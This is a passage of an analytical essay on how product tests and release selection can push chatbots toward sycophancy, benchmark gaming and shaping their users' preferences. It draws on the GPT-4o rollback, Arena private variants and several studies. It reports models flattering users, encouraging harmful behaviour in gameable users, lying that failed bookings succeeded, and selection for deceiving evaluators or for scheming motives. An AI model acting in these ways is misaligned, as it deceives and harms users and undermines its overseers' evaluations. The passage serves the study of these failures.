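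Several other causes remain possible. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. GG was also already too flattering, so the changes introduced in the April update cannot explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

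The complaints also don't show that HH would have failed on its own metrics. The people in the A/B test liked it, and the people who complained in public were OpenAI's most vocal users. OpenAI withdrew the model too soon for anyone to learn whether most users would have tired of the flattery or kept coming back for it. A longer test would have caught the problem in the first case and made HH look even better in the second.

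### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. Under the new rules, a tester's objection can block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

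In August 2025 OpenAI said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, rather than whether people liked an answer in the moment, though it still tracked whether they returned.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some of them found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. By early 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI planned to retire it on 13 February. Some of those users objected strongly, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved.

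These events show that reducing sycophancy can make some of a company's users less enthusiastic, as one would expect if flattery had been raising the launch metric. They do not show that OpenAI went back to releasing sycophantic models. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether the new rules work. As of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Its brief also listed as open questions who had approved the April update and what scores a model needed for release.

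### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies also select variants for a public audience. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. A high ranking brings publicity, so competing companies can all use the score as a launch metric.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies tested many private variants and could then publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on an Arena leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

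To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both final candidates in internal testing. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent with ordinary noise. It estimates that a company that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain only about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also defends the practice, arguing that a benchmark is meant to help companies find their best model.

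The 11-point estimate measures the effect of luck, the winner's curse again. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this effect, but not a real difference in what voters like. If one of 27 variants wins because it is chattier or more flattering, it will keep winning with new voters, and its score will accurately measure how often people prefer it. Whether it is also the best model depends on whether visitors can recognise a good answer in a short exchange, which is the same problem OpenAI had with HH.

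Meta's Llama 4 entry on the LMArena leaderboard, an experimental version of a model called Maverick, reached second place. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta had released. The released Maverick ranked 32nd in April 2025, according to The Decoder (2025), although the differences in score between models were often small. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025).

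This gaming was deliberate. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. But a company that honestly released its highest-scoring variant would have given its users the chattier model.

Private testing also supplies data for training. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants on the leaderboard from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

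Singh and colleagues recommended limiting private variants, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants, but it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. To get a score for a model available early on Arena, a company must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's, but companies can still select for whatever voters like.

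### Selection for deception

Harris applies his tree of self-designing programs to the case where evaluators can be fooled. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its deception, meaning its success at manipulating the evaluators. Selection then drives both to the highest values the designs can reach.

The proof builds on his earlier result that, with bounded fitness and locked copies, average fitness converges to its maximum. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the maximum is 13. When average fitness reaches 12.9, deception must contribute at least 2.9, because capability contributes no more than 10. As the average approaches 13, both contributions must approach their maximums.

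In the flattery example, each trait's spread determined how much it rose. In Harris's model, a small reward for deception affects how long selection takes but not where it ends. Even if deception could contribute at most 0.01, selection would eventually raise its contribution to 0.01.

The result depends on the assumptions that any level of capability can go with any level of deception, and that deception doesn't affect how well a program designs capable successors. If capability and deception conflict, the outcome can be better or worse, depending on how much deception raises the measured score. Suppose only two designs are possible, an honest one with a capability of 10 and a deceptive one with a capability of 8. If deception adds 1 to the score, the honest design wins by 10 to 9. If it adds 3, the deceptive design wins by 11 to 10, and real capability is 8 instead of 10.

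Harris's remedy is to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that impressing people brings no advantage. He says this could remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators but would not prevent reward hacking, since a program might still exploit a flaw in the task.

The remedy is hard to apply to chatbots. A return rate is an objective count, but people decide whether to return partly on the basis of what the chatbot tells them. Selecting on it can therefore favour a chatbot that misleads users about how much it has helped them. Using another AI model as the judge, as AWS does with its automatic evaluators, replaces a human who could be fooled with a program that could also be fooled. Objective criteria work best where a machine can check the answer directly, as with a mathematical proof or a planning puzzle, but many questions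 that people bring to a chatbot can't be checked this way.

### Guardrails, tests and vetoes

A guardrail metric can stop gaming only if it measures the trait that is increasing. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's other checks could not make up for the missing test.

A test for flattery requires few resources. If a model flatters in about 10% of its answers, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 14,400 test prompts per variant, by the same rule that gives the number of users for an A/B test. A company can run these prompts without exposing any users to the candidate model. The test only has to measure how the model behaves, so it avoids the usual weakness of offline scores, which is that they poorly predict what users will do.

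In the flattery example, the company could subtract each candidate's estimated flattery from its rating before choosing the best of four. The outcome depends on how much of the variation in flattery the test detects.

| Variation in flattery that the test detects | Average gain in helpfulness | Average gain in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| Three-quarters of the variance | 0.73 | 0.73 |
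| All | 1.03 | 0 |

Even an imperfect test lets less flattery through and makes the choice depend more on helpfulness. But in the middle row, all of the remaining rise is flattery that the test does not detect. After many releases, the model would do no worse on the test but would flatter its users in subtler ways. Georgetown Law cites experts who warn that sycophancy may become more skilful and harder to notice.

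A company can also act during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty for agreeing with the user. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief in the prompt. This definition covers agreeing with a user's factual error, but it is less clear how it applies to a bad business idea or excessive praise. Single-prompt tests may also miss behaviour that develops over a long conversation or depends on the chatbot's memory of the user.

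Another weakness of guardrails is that they usually compare each candidate with the version then in production. If each release may raise sycophancy by up to half a percentage point, 20 releases can raise it by 10 points without violating the guardrail. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference, such as a model from before the drift began or an absolute limit, reveals the cumulative increase. A sycophancy guardrail that compared HH with GG, for example, would have used a baseline that was already too flattering.

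Expert testers can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure, as they did in April 2025, when their objection gave OpenAI information that the A/B test could not. If flattery raises approval, a flattering model will win the test just as a helpful one will, so a win is no evidence against a complaint about flattery and may even slightly support it. In the example with four candidates, the bigger the winner's lead, the more flattery one should expect from the winner.

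A veto also has drawbacks. Testers can dislike a harmless change of tone, and a team that often blocks popular models will come under pressure to stop. OpenAI wrote its new rule and can set it aside, and the Code Orange memo came less than six months later. Vetoes also take time, and a release cycle as short as Composer's is too short for people to test each version by hand. With a cycle that short, people would have to apply the veto to the reward, before training starts.

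## When the loop changes the users

The calculations for bandits and for choosing the best of several candidates assume that users stay the same, but real users change. People searching on Google learned to ignore ads after seeing too many poor ones, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a chatbot user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. A variant can therefore raise its score either by serving users better or by making them easier to please.

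In a bandit problem, the reward depends only on the option picked. If users change, it also depends on what earlier options did to them, so the problem needs a state, a description of the situation that each action can alter. For a chatbot, the state would include its users' habits and tastes. A problem with states, actions, rewards and rules for how actions change the state is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The value of action a in state s is

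Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the total reward to expect from there on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A learner with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning that it learns only from immediate rewards.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The system may change who its users are, for example by driving some people away, or it may change what each user wants. Such changes can be good, as with a collision alarm that is meant to change how people drive. The concern is that a system meant to predict what people like may instead make their preferences easier to predict.

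### A myopic learner inside an outer loop

A myopic learner is not trained to change its users for later benefit. But an outer loop that runs several such learners for a while and keeps the best can select those that happened to change their users in ways that improved their later results. Krueger and colleagues showed that this can happen without any change to the reward.

Their outer loop was population-based training, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). It trains many models in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the size of its learning steps. Every T training steps, it compares their performance. The worst models copy the weights and settings of the best, and the method then makes small random changes to the settings for variety. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the bottom 20% copy the top 20%. The score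 used for selection can differ from the one used in training, as it usually does when a company trains a model and then tests it on users.

The simplest experiment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Each round, the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
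|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always pays 1/2 more now but lowers the next reward by 1, so a learner should cooperate only if γ is above 1/2. A myopic learner should always defect. In the long run, a learner that cooperates with probability p earns on average

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

per round. Constant cooperation earns 0 and constant defection earns −1/2, so selection between learners favours cooperators even though each learner's own training pushes it to defect. Despite its friendly name, cooperation is the behaviour that the test is meant to catch, because it gives up reward now to create a more profitable state later.

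Without the outer loop, learners trained by REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect, but population-based training often led them to cooperate. They cooperated more in larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy. Shorter intervals give training less time to push learners back towards defection before the next round of selection.

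Cooperation appeared even with T = 1, when the outer loop compares only single rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it starts from the better state. If one of five cooperators switches to defection, it earns 1/2, and another learner copies it. Two rounds later both defectors earn −1/2 while the others still earn 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors.

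Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation without an outer loop, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. With γ = 0 and a specially chosen starting point, Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. An A/B test can pick up the same correlation, because it compares averages without separating a variant's quality from the state of the users that variant has shaped.

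This effect is probably weaker in product tests than in the dilemma. The dilemma experiments used populations of up to 1,000 learners, whereas Copilot had 24 candidates over two releases. Changes in real users may also take weeks to bring a benefit, rather than one round.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten article topics. Each time the recommender shows a topic to a type of user, that type becomes more interested in it. Users also visit more often when they see topics they like. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the current click.

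The experiment compared learners with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate learners every ten steps. It ran 20 learners at a time, each with its own simulated audience, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the audience.

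An accurate recommender may cause more drift than an inaccurate one simply because it keeps showing people their favourite topics. When Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and it caused less at low accuracy.

The simulated users change because the designers wrote rules that make them change. The experiment therefore shows that selection can speed up such a change, but it doesn't show that real readers behave this way. The result also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

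### Rotating learners, and a different score

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates in the dilemma, the benefit then goes to the next learner to arrive, a rival in the next selection. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before selection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although learners in populations of 10 with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

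Swapping learners between audiences failed in the news simulation. The audiences start out the same but diverge as learners influence them, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. With population-based training, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random starting points. Swapping audiences slowed learning and reduced drift at first, but later it made the recommenders more accurate and increased drift. They point out that a learner eventually returns to each audience, so swapping weakens but doesn't remove the incentive to change users.

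Their alternative changes the score. The designers first identify the "delicate" part of the state, for which it is hard to specify a goal and easy to do deliberate harm. In the news simulation, this is users' interests but not their loyalty, which a good service may fairly earn. An action then gets the score

score(a) = E[U(a, Z₀)]

where U is the total reward and Z₀ is the delicate state as it would have developed under a default policy. The score includes the action's other effects, but the system gains nothing by changing Z.

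In one example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the score is calculated as though the person were still on the path, pushing brings no benefit, so the agent takes the long path.

In the news simulation, selecting on such a score reduced the drift in interests without meaningfully lowering accuracy. Some drift remained because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing a system's incentive to change people is therefore enough only if unintended changes are unlikely to harm them.

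*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the change in users' preferences itself. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and caps the shift both at each step and in total. Both proposals depend on knowing what would have happened otherwise. A simulation can provide this, but Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments by themselves can identify path-specific effects only over a single time step.

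### Who keeps which variant

In an A/B test, each variant's environment is its group of users. If people keep the same variant for weeks, the variant benefits from changes it made in them earlier. If the company frequently reassigns people at random, those changes spread across all the groups, as in context swapping.

Suppose chatbot A brings back 60% of ordinary users each week. Chatbot B is more annoying and brings back 58%, but each week it turns a tenth of its remaining ordinary users into attached ones. Attached users are 20 percentage points more likely to return than ordinary users, whichever chatbot they get.

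| Week | B's lead if users keep their chatbot | B's lead if users are reassigned weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| 2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | +1.8 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +3.4 | −2.0 |

With weekly reassignment, both chatbots always have the same share of attached users, so B gains no advantage from having created them. The table would look the same if B instead taught people to write better prompts and they returned because the product had become more useful to them. Fixed assignment credits a variant for both harmful and beneficial changes to its users, while reassignment hides both.

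Chai, which runs a platform for entertaining chatbots, uses fixed assignment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a test in which each of several systems had its own group of new users for 30 days. The most successful version favoured replies that it predicted would keep the conversation going without the user asking for another attempt. It raised retention on day 30 by 30.3% relative to a version without a reward model. The increase could reflect better conversations, attachment that people formed over the month, or both.

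In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also kept each group of new Chai users on the same system for 30 days. One system, Blended, picked one of three models at random for every reply. The test could measure lasting changes in users caused by Blended as a whole, but not by any one of its models, because the same users talked to all three.

By contrast, the team behind a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa randomly assigned a policy to each conversation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) says the team discarded returning users' scores because earlier conversations could influence them. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded any lasting benefit. AWS's service for testing agents assigns variants by session. This gives more data points than assigning them by user, but one person may get several variants, so a company can't cleanly measure outcomes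 such as retention. GrowthBook's *How to A/B Test AI* recommends assigning variants by user when people return to a product repeatedly. The tests at Copilot and Meta usually lasted about a week, so they could reward only fast changes in users.

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, discusses unstable cookies and survivorship bias as problems in long tests. People who delete their cookies may end up in a different group, and if users who dislike a variant leave, the remaining users make it look better than it is.

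Short exposures exaggerate the effect of novelty. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com in which people clicked on a changed Mail button until they learned it had changed. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them. A test that exposed new people every day would have kept measuring this temporary effect.

Google's studies of ads blindness combined the two designs by comparing a long-term group with a fresh sample of users each day. The fresh samples show how the treatment performs on users shaped by the old product. Their results are close to a path-specific score with the old product as the default, and an experiment can measure them directly because each exposure lasts only a day.

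A chatbot company could use the same design and investigate any difference between the two groups before counting it in a variant's favor. But the design needs extra users and months of testing, and people may notice when a chatbot's character changes for a day. Hohnhold and colleagues add that the design measures learning only for whole groups, so it would not identify the individuals who had become attached.

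### Users shaped by the previous release

Even if every test is too short to reward a variant for changing its users, each release still affects who takes part in the next test. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like flattery and half dislike it, and a flattering version keeps 90% of the first group and 80% of the second each month. After six months without new arrivals, 67% of the remaining users like flattery. An even more flattering version may now win a test it would have lost before.

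Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later encounter. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguish two goals. A stable model is the best one for the users it has created. An optimal model performs better with the users it creates than any other model would with the users that *it* creates. A company can be stuck with a stable model that is far from optimal, as in this invented example:

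| Chatbot | Return rate among people used to long answers | Return rate among people used to short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives long answers | 50% | 50% |
| Gives short answers | 45% | 60% |

If the chatbot with long answers is already in production, the one with short answers loses every short test by 5 points. But 60% of people would return if they had time to get used to short answers. A long test with fixed groups could show this, so a company that ignores lasting changes in users also misses real improvements.

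The basic theory assumes that users respond to each new model as if it were the first, which makes the problem similar to a bandit. A later version has a memory. If Qₜ is the distribution of users after release t and θ is the new model, then

Qₜ = Tr(θ, Qₜ₋₁)

where Tr describes how the model changes the previous population. This is a Markov decision process in which the state is the user population and the action is a release. Wei and colleagues use a similar state for models trained on selected outputs, made up of the current model and its users' current preferences.

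Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a company observes its users' new behaviour as well as the overall score, so methods designed for this problem can learn more efficiently than general reinforcement learning. But they know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of deployed models. Experiments in the field use simulated users or real data with simulated reactions.

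### Learning whom to manipulate

A system can also exploit differences between users without changing anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave positive ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

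That model scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so the model would have passed a guardrail based on them. Mixing in safety training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

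An A/B test would only weakly favor such targeting. If manipulation raises the approval rate by 20 points among 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 points. With approval near 50%, the usual sample-size rule requires 250,000 users per variant to detect that change. A model trained on individual ratings can learn the targeting much more easily, because each rating links a response to the kind of person who liked it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about training on deployment data than about choosing among releases.

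The simulated users are also a serious limitation. One language model wrote their backgrounds, and others generated their reactions. Most settings had no delayed effect on the user, but in one the chatbot learned to nudge users towards harmful actions that they would enjoy and then reward with better ratings. Training over horizons of up to ten steps did not clearly increase the harm, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about what better methods might do.

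### Evidence from real people

Experiments with real participants show that chatbots can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred whether they had originally wanted to talk to an AI or a person.

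People made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have faded. Shi and colleagues therefore also used a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports that heavier users in this trial were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavier use.

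A larger trial shows why the choice of metric matters as much as the length of a test. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

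Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions were no more helpful and brought no discernible benefit to users' wellbeing or social lives. A longer test would therefore have reduced the advantage of relationship-seeking if it was based on ratings, but might have increased it if it was based on people's desire to come back.

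These trials involved real people, but the researchers chose the chatbots' behaviour and told people when to talk to them. There is less evidence from deployed products. Google's advertising studies show that a product can change its users, and that a company can measure the change and respond to it. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, also from Google, describes a deployed reinforcement learning system rewarded for user behaviour that predicts more frequent visits over five months. This reward explicitly credits the system for lasting changes in people's habits, whether or not the changes benefit them.

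Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Selecting models that keep users returning could have caused this, but so could training on human preferences or a deliberate choice to make chatbots warmer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found little direct evidence that deployed systems shape preferences for commercial ends, although it cites experiments in which biased language models shifted people's opinions.

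## Human decisions, and what a selected model aims at

If chatbots became more relationship-seeking because their makers wanted them warmer, the makers' decisions explain the change without reinforcement learning. They chose what to build, tested it and released it. The same may be true of most releases. People at a company look at the results and decide what to do, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy by a fixed formula.

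### Is a release cycle just management?

Unlike an update formula, those people can read transcripts and reject a winner for a reason that no metric covers, or decide that the metric itself is wrong. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* reports that Netflix staff applied three launch rules to data from 123 past A/B tests. They estimated that a new rule would have raised the total gain on the company's main long-term measure by about 33%. Netflix adopted the rule, although the evidence fell just short of the usual significance threshold. REINFORCE has no step for replacing its own reward. On this view, a release cycle is ordinary management, and calling it reinforcement learning makes human choices look like the output of an algorithm.

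The power to overrule a metric matters only if people use it. If a company releases nearly every version that wins its experiment and almost nothing else, its products change much as they would under a fixed rule. Weighing a dozen metrics by judgement doesn't avoid this. If staff will always accept answers that are 1% slower in return for 2% more returning users, that trade-off is an implicit reward.

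Staff also have a good reason to defer to the test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 200 practitioners guessed the outcomes of eight real A/B tests and got 2.3 right on average, no better than chance. A manager therefore has little basis for rejecting the winning version because they expect users to dislike it. A rejection is easier to defend if it is based on something the metric leaves out, as when OpenAI's testers objected to the flattering GPT-4o.

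Human judgement can also make launches too easy. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes how analysts may check the results every day and stop the first time they support a launch, or choose the metric or group of users after seeing the results. This discretion adds noise to the selection without making it more careful.

### What a record of launch decisions would show

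Suppose a company releases a fraction a of the candidates that win on its metric and a fraction b of the others. If a fraction p of candidates win, the covariance between winning and being released is p(1 − p)(a − b). The difference a − b therefore measures how much the metric influences releases. It is 1 if the company releases every winner and no other candidate, and 0 if winning makes no difference.

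For American city governments, a − b is close to 0. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials, mostly of letters or emails to residents, in 30 cities. The cities adopted 10 of the 33 ideas that had brought a significant improvement and 10 of the 40 that had not, so a − b was about 0.05, which could easily be chance. The difference was much larger between trials that had changed an existing letter (67% adopted) and those that had introduced a new one (12%). The leading explanation is inertia. Treating these cities as reinforcement learners would give poor predictions of their decisions, even though they ran proper experiments.

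Part of Amazon's shopping service is nearer the other extreme. In September 2024, its software began blocking any launch that failed the official rule, according to *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026). That makes b zero but does not determine a, since a team can still hold back a feature that qualifies.

The public accounts of ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta's chatbots don't give these two shares. Schultzberg and colleagues at Spotify, which has a standard rule for recommending launches, write that the heuristics behind such decisions are "seldom transparent" in the industry. A short record would also leave the refusal rate uncertain. A company that has released all of its last seven winners could still have a true refusal rate as high as 35%. After 50 winners without a refusal, the upper limit falls to about 6%.

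Which winners people reject also matters. Suppose 100 candidates go through tests, 50 flattering and 50 plain, and 30 of the flattering ones and 20 of the plain ones win.

| Winners refused | Flattering releases | Plain releases | Flattering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 10, at random | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| 10, all flattering | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 1, flattering | 29 | 20 | 59% |

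Refusing a fifth of the winning candidates can remove the selection for flattery or leave it unchanged, depending on which ones people refuse. Refusing one in 50 does very little, even if people choose well. A useful record would therefore list every candidate, including those the company turned down, with its metric results, measured behaviour, the decision and the reason for it.

An analyst could also use such a record to fit a rule to one year's decisions and predict the next year's. If the predictions are accurate, the company has had a stable implicit reward, and the reinforcement learning description loses little by leaving the people out. If the predictions fail whenever staff change their minds about what matters, the management description is better.

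### People who pursue the metric

The Amazon case also shows that people respond to a metric before any launch decision. Kessler models a product team that earns credit for the measured gains of its launches, and a shopping page owner who cares about the true gains. If the owner takes the measurements at face value, the team gets credit for noise.

For example, suppose none of a team's ideas have any effect, and the team launches every idea that tests positive. If the measurement error has standard deviation s, each test adds 0.4s to the team's reported gains on average. Splitting the same users among four tests instead of one doubles the error in each, so the team reports eight times as much gain. Correct shrinkage removes these false gains by reducing each estimate to zero.

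The page owner switched from roughly unshrunk results to properly shrunk ones in 2024. Kessler compared the same five months before and after the switch and found that the number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error by over 30%. The estimated spread of true effects roughly doubled on the main metric, though that estimate is imprecise. Launches fell by more than half, yet the estimated value of testing rose by about 60%. The launch criteria changed at the same time, so these differences can't all be attributed to the new scoring, but another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring had no such differences.

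In a bandit problem, changing the reward changes which options the algorithm picks, but not the list of options. At Amazon, the list itself seems to have changed because the people who write it wanted credit. People in a release cycle can therefore pursue the metric even when the model being released has no aims. Kessler also proves, under some further assumptions, that as tests become cheaper, a team judged on unshrunk results moves towards running as many tests as possible of the least ambitious ideas. This suggests a risk for companies that let AI systems generate variants at almost no cost.

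### Scoring well, habits and aims

Suppose a chatbot that often ends its answers with a question has won a retention test. After a correction for luck, the result supports the claim that the chatbot scores well with those users in those weeks. Claiming that its habit of asking questions helped it score well requires evidence that the questions, rather than something else about the chatbot, brought people back.

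A much stronger claim is that the chatbot aims to score well. A chatbot with that aim would stop asking questions if it believed they drove users away, while one that asked only out of habit would continue. An ordinary A/B test can't distinguish the two because they produce the same conversations. A high score also doesn't require an aim, since Bing's bug was profitable without having one.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small example of selection without aims. They made two copies of a set of multiple-choice science questions, and began every prompt in one copy with the label A and every prompt in the other with B. They then fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on 1,500 sample answers from two invented characters. Alice answers the questions in set A correctly and refuses those in set B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, which shows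 which character the model is playing. After fine-tuning, the model played each about half the time.

Next they trained the model by reinforcement learning on set A alone, rewarding correct answers. Alice took over completely, and accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on set A but fell from 0.40 to 0 on set B. Training on set B instead promoted Bob and had the opposite result.

The model hadn't lost any knowledge, since the questions were the same. It hadn't gained much either, because the original model, before it learned the two characters, had scored 0.65. Training had mostly changed which character answered. (One might expect accuracy on A to double when Alice's share doubles. It did so in a preliminary check that sampled answers at random. The main results used the model's most likely answer each time, which exaggerates small differences between the characters.)

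A model's success in a product test is little evidence of how it will behave in other settings. A company might choose a model based on casual conversations and then sell it as a coding agent. Use by later users can also differ from the test. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the questions by year, and each character answered only up to a certain year. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved the answers for each of those years, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

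The same pattern appeared in larger models and when the two sets came from different reading and science tests. But Barzdukas and colleagues designed the characters to fail outside the training set, so the experiments show that selection can have this effect but don't measure how often it does. An ordinary chatbot that is helpful in one setting is usually helpful in others.

### The behavioural selection model

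*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a more general account of how selection shapes what a model aims at. It treats a model's behaviour as the work of many internal "cognitive patterns", which gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to strengthen them. Three kinds of motive can score equally well:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward, or wants to be the model that gets deployed.
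- A schemer wants something else in the long run and seeks deployment as a means to it.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives and habits that together happen to score well.

All three might end an answer with a question, but they behave differently once the situation changes. Mallen (2026) argues in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that motives matter for this reason. A model that cheats out of many small habits is unlikely to carry out an unprecedented plan, while one that pursues the reward itself may look for new ways to get it.

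These motives can't be told apart by score, so which one the model ends up with also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from selection that makes a motive more or less likely to arise. Examples include the model's pretraining on human text and a possible bias of neural networks towards simple solutions. They don't expect the model to end up with the best-scoring motive automatically, because training never optimises behaviour hard enough to guarantee that.

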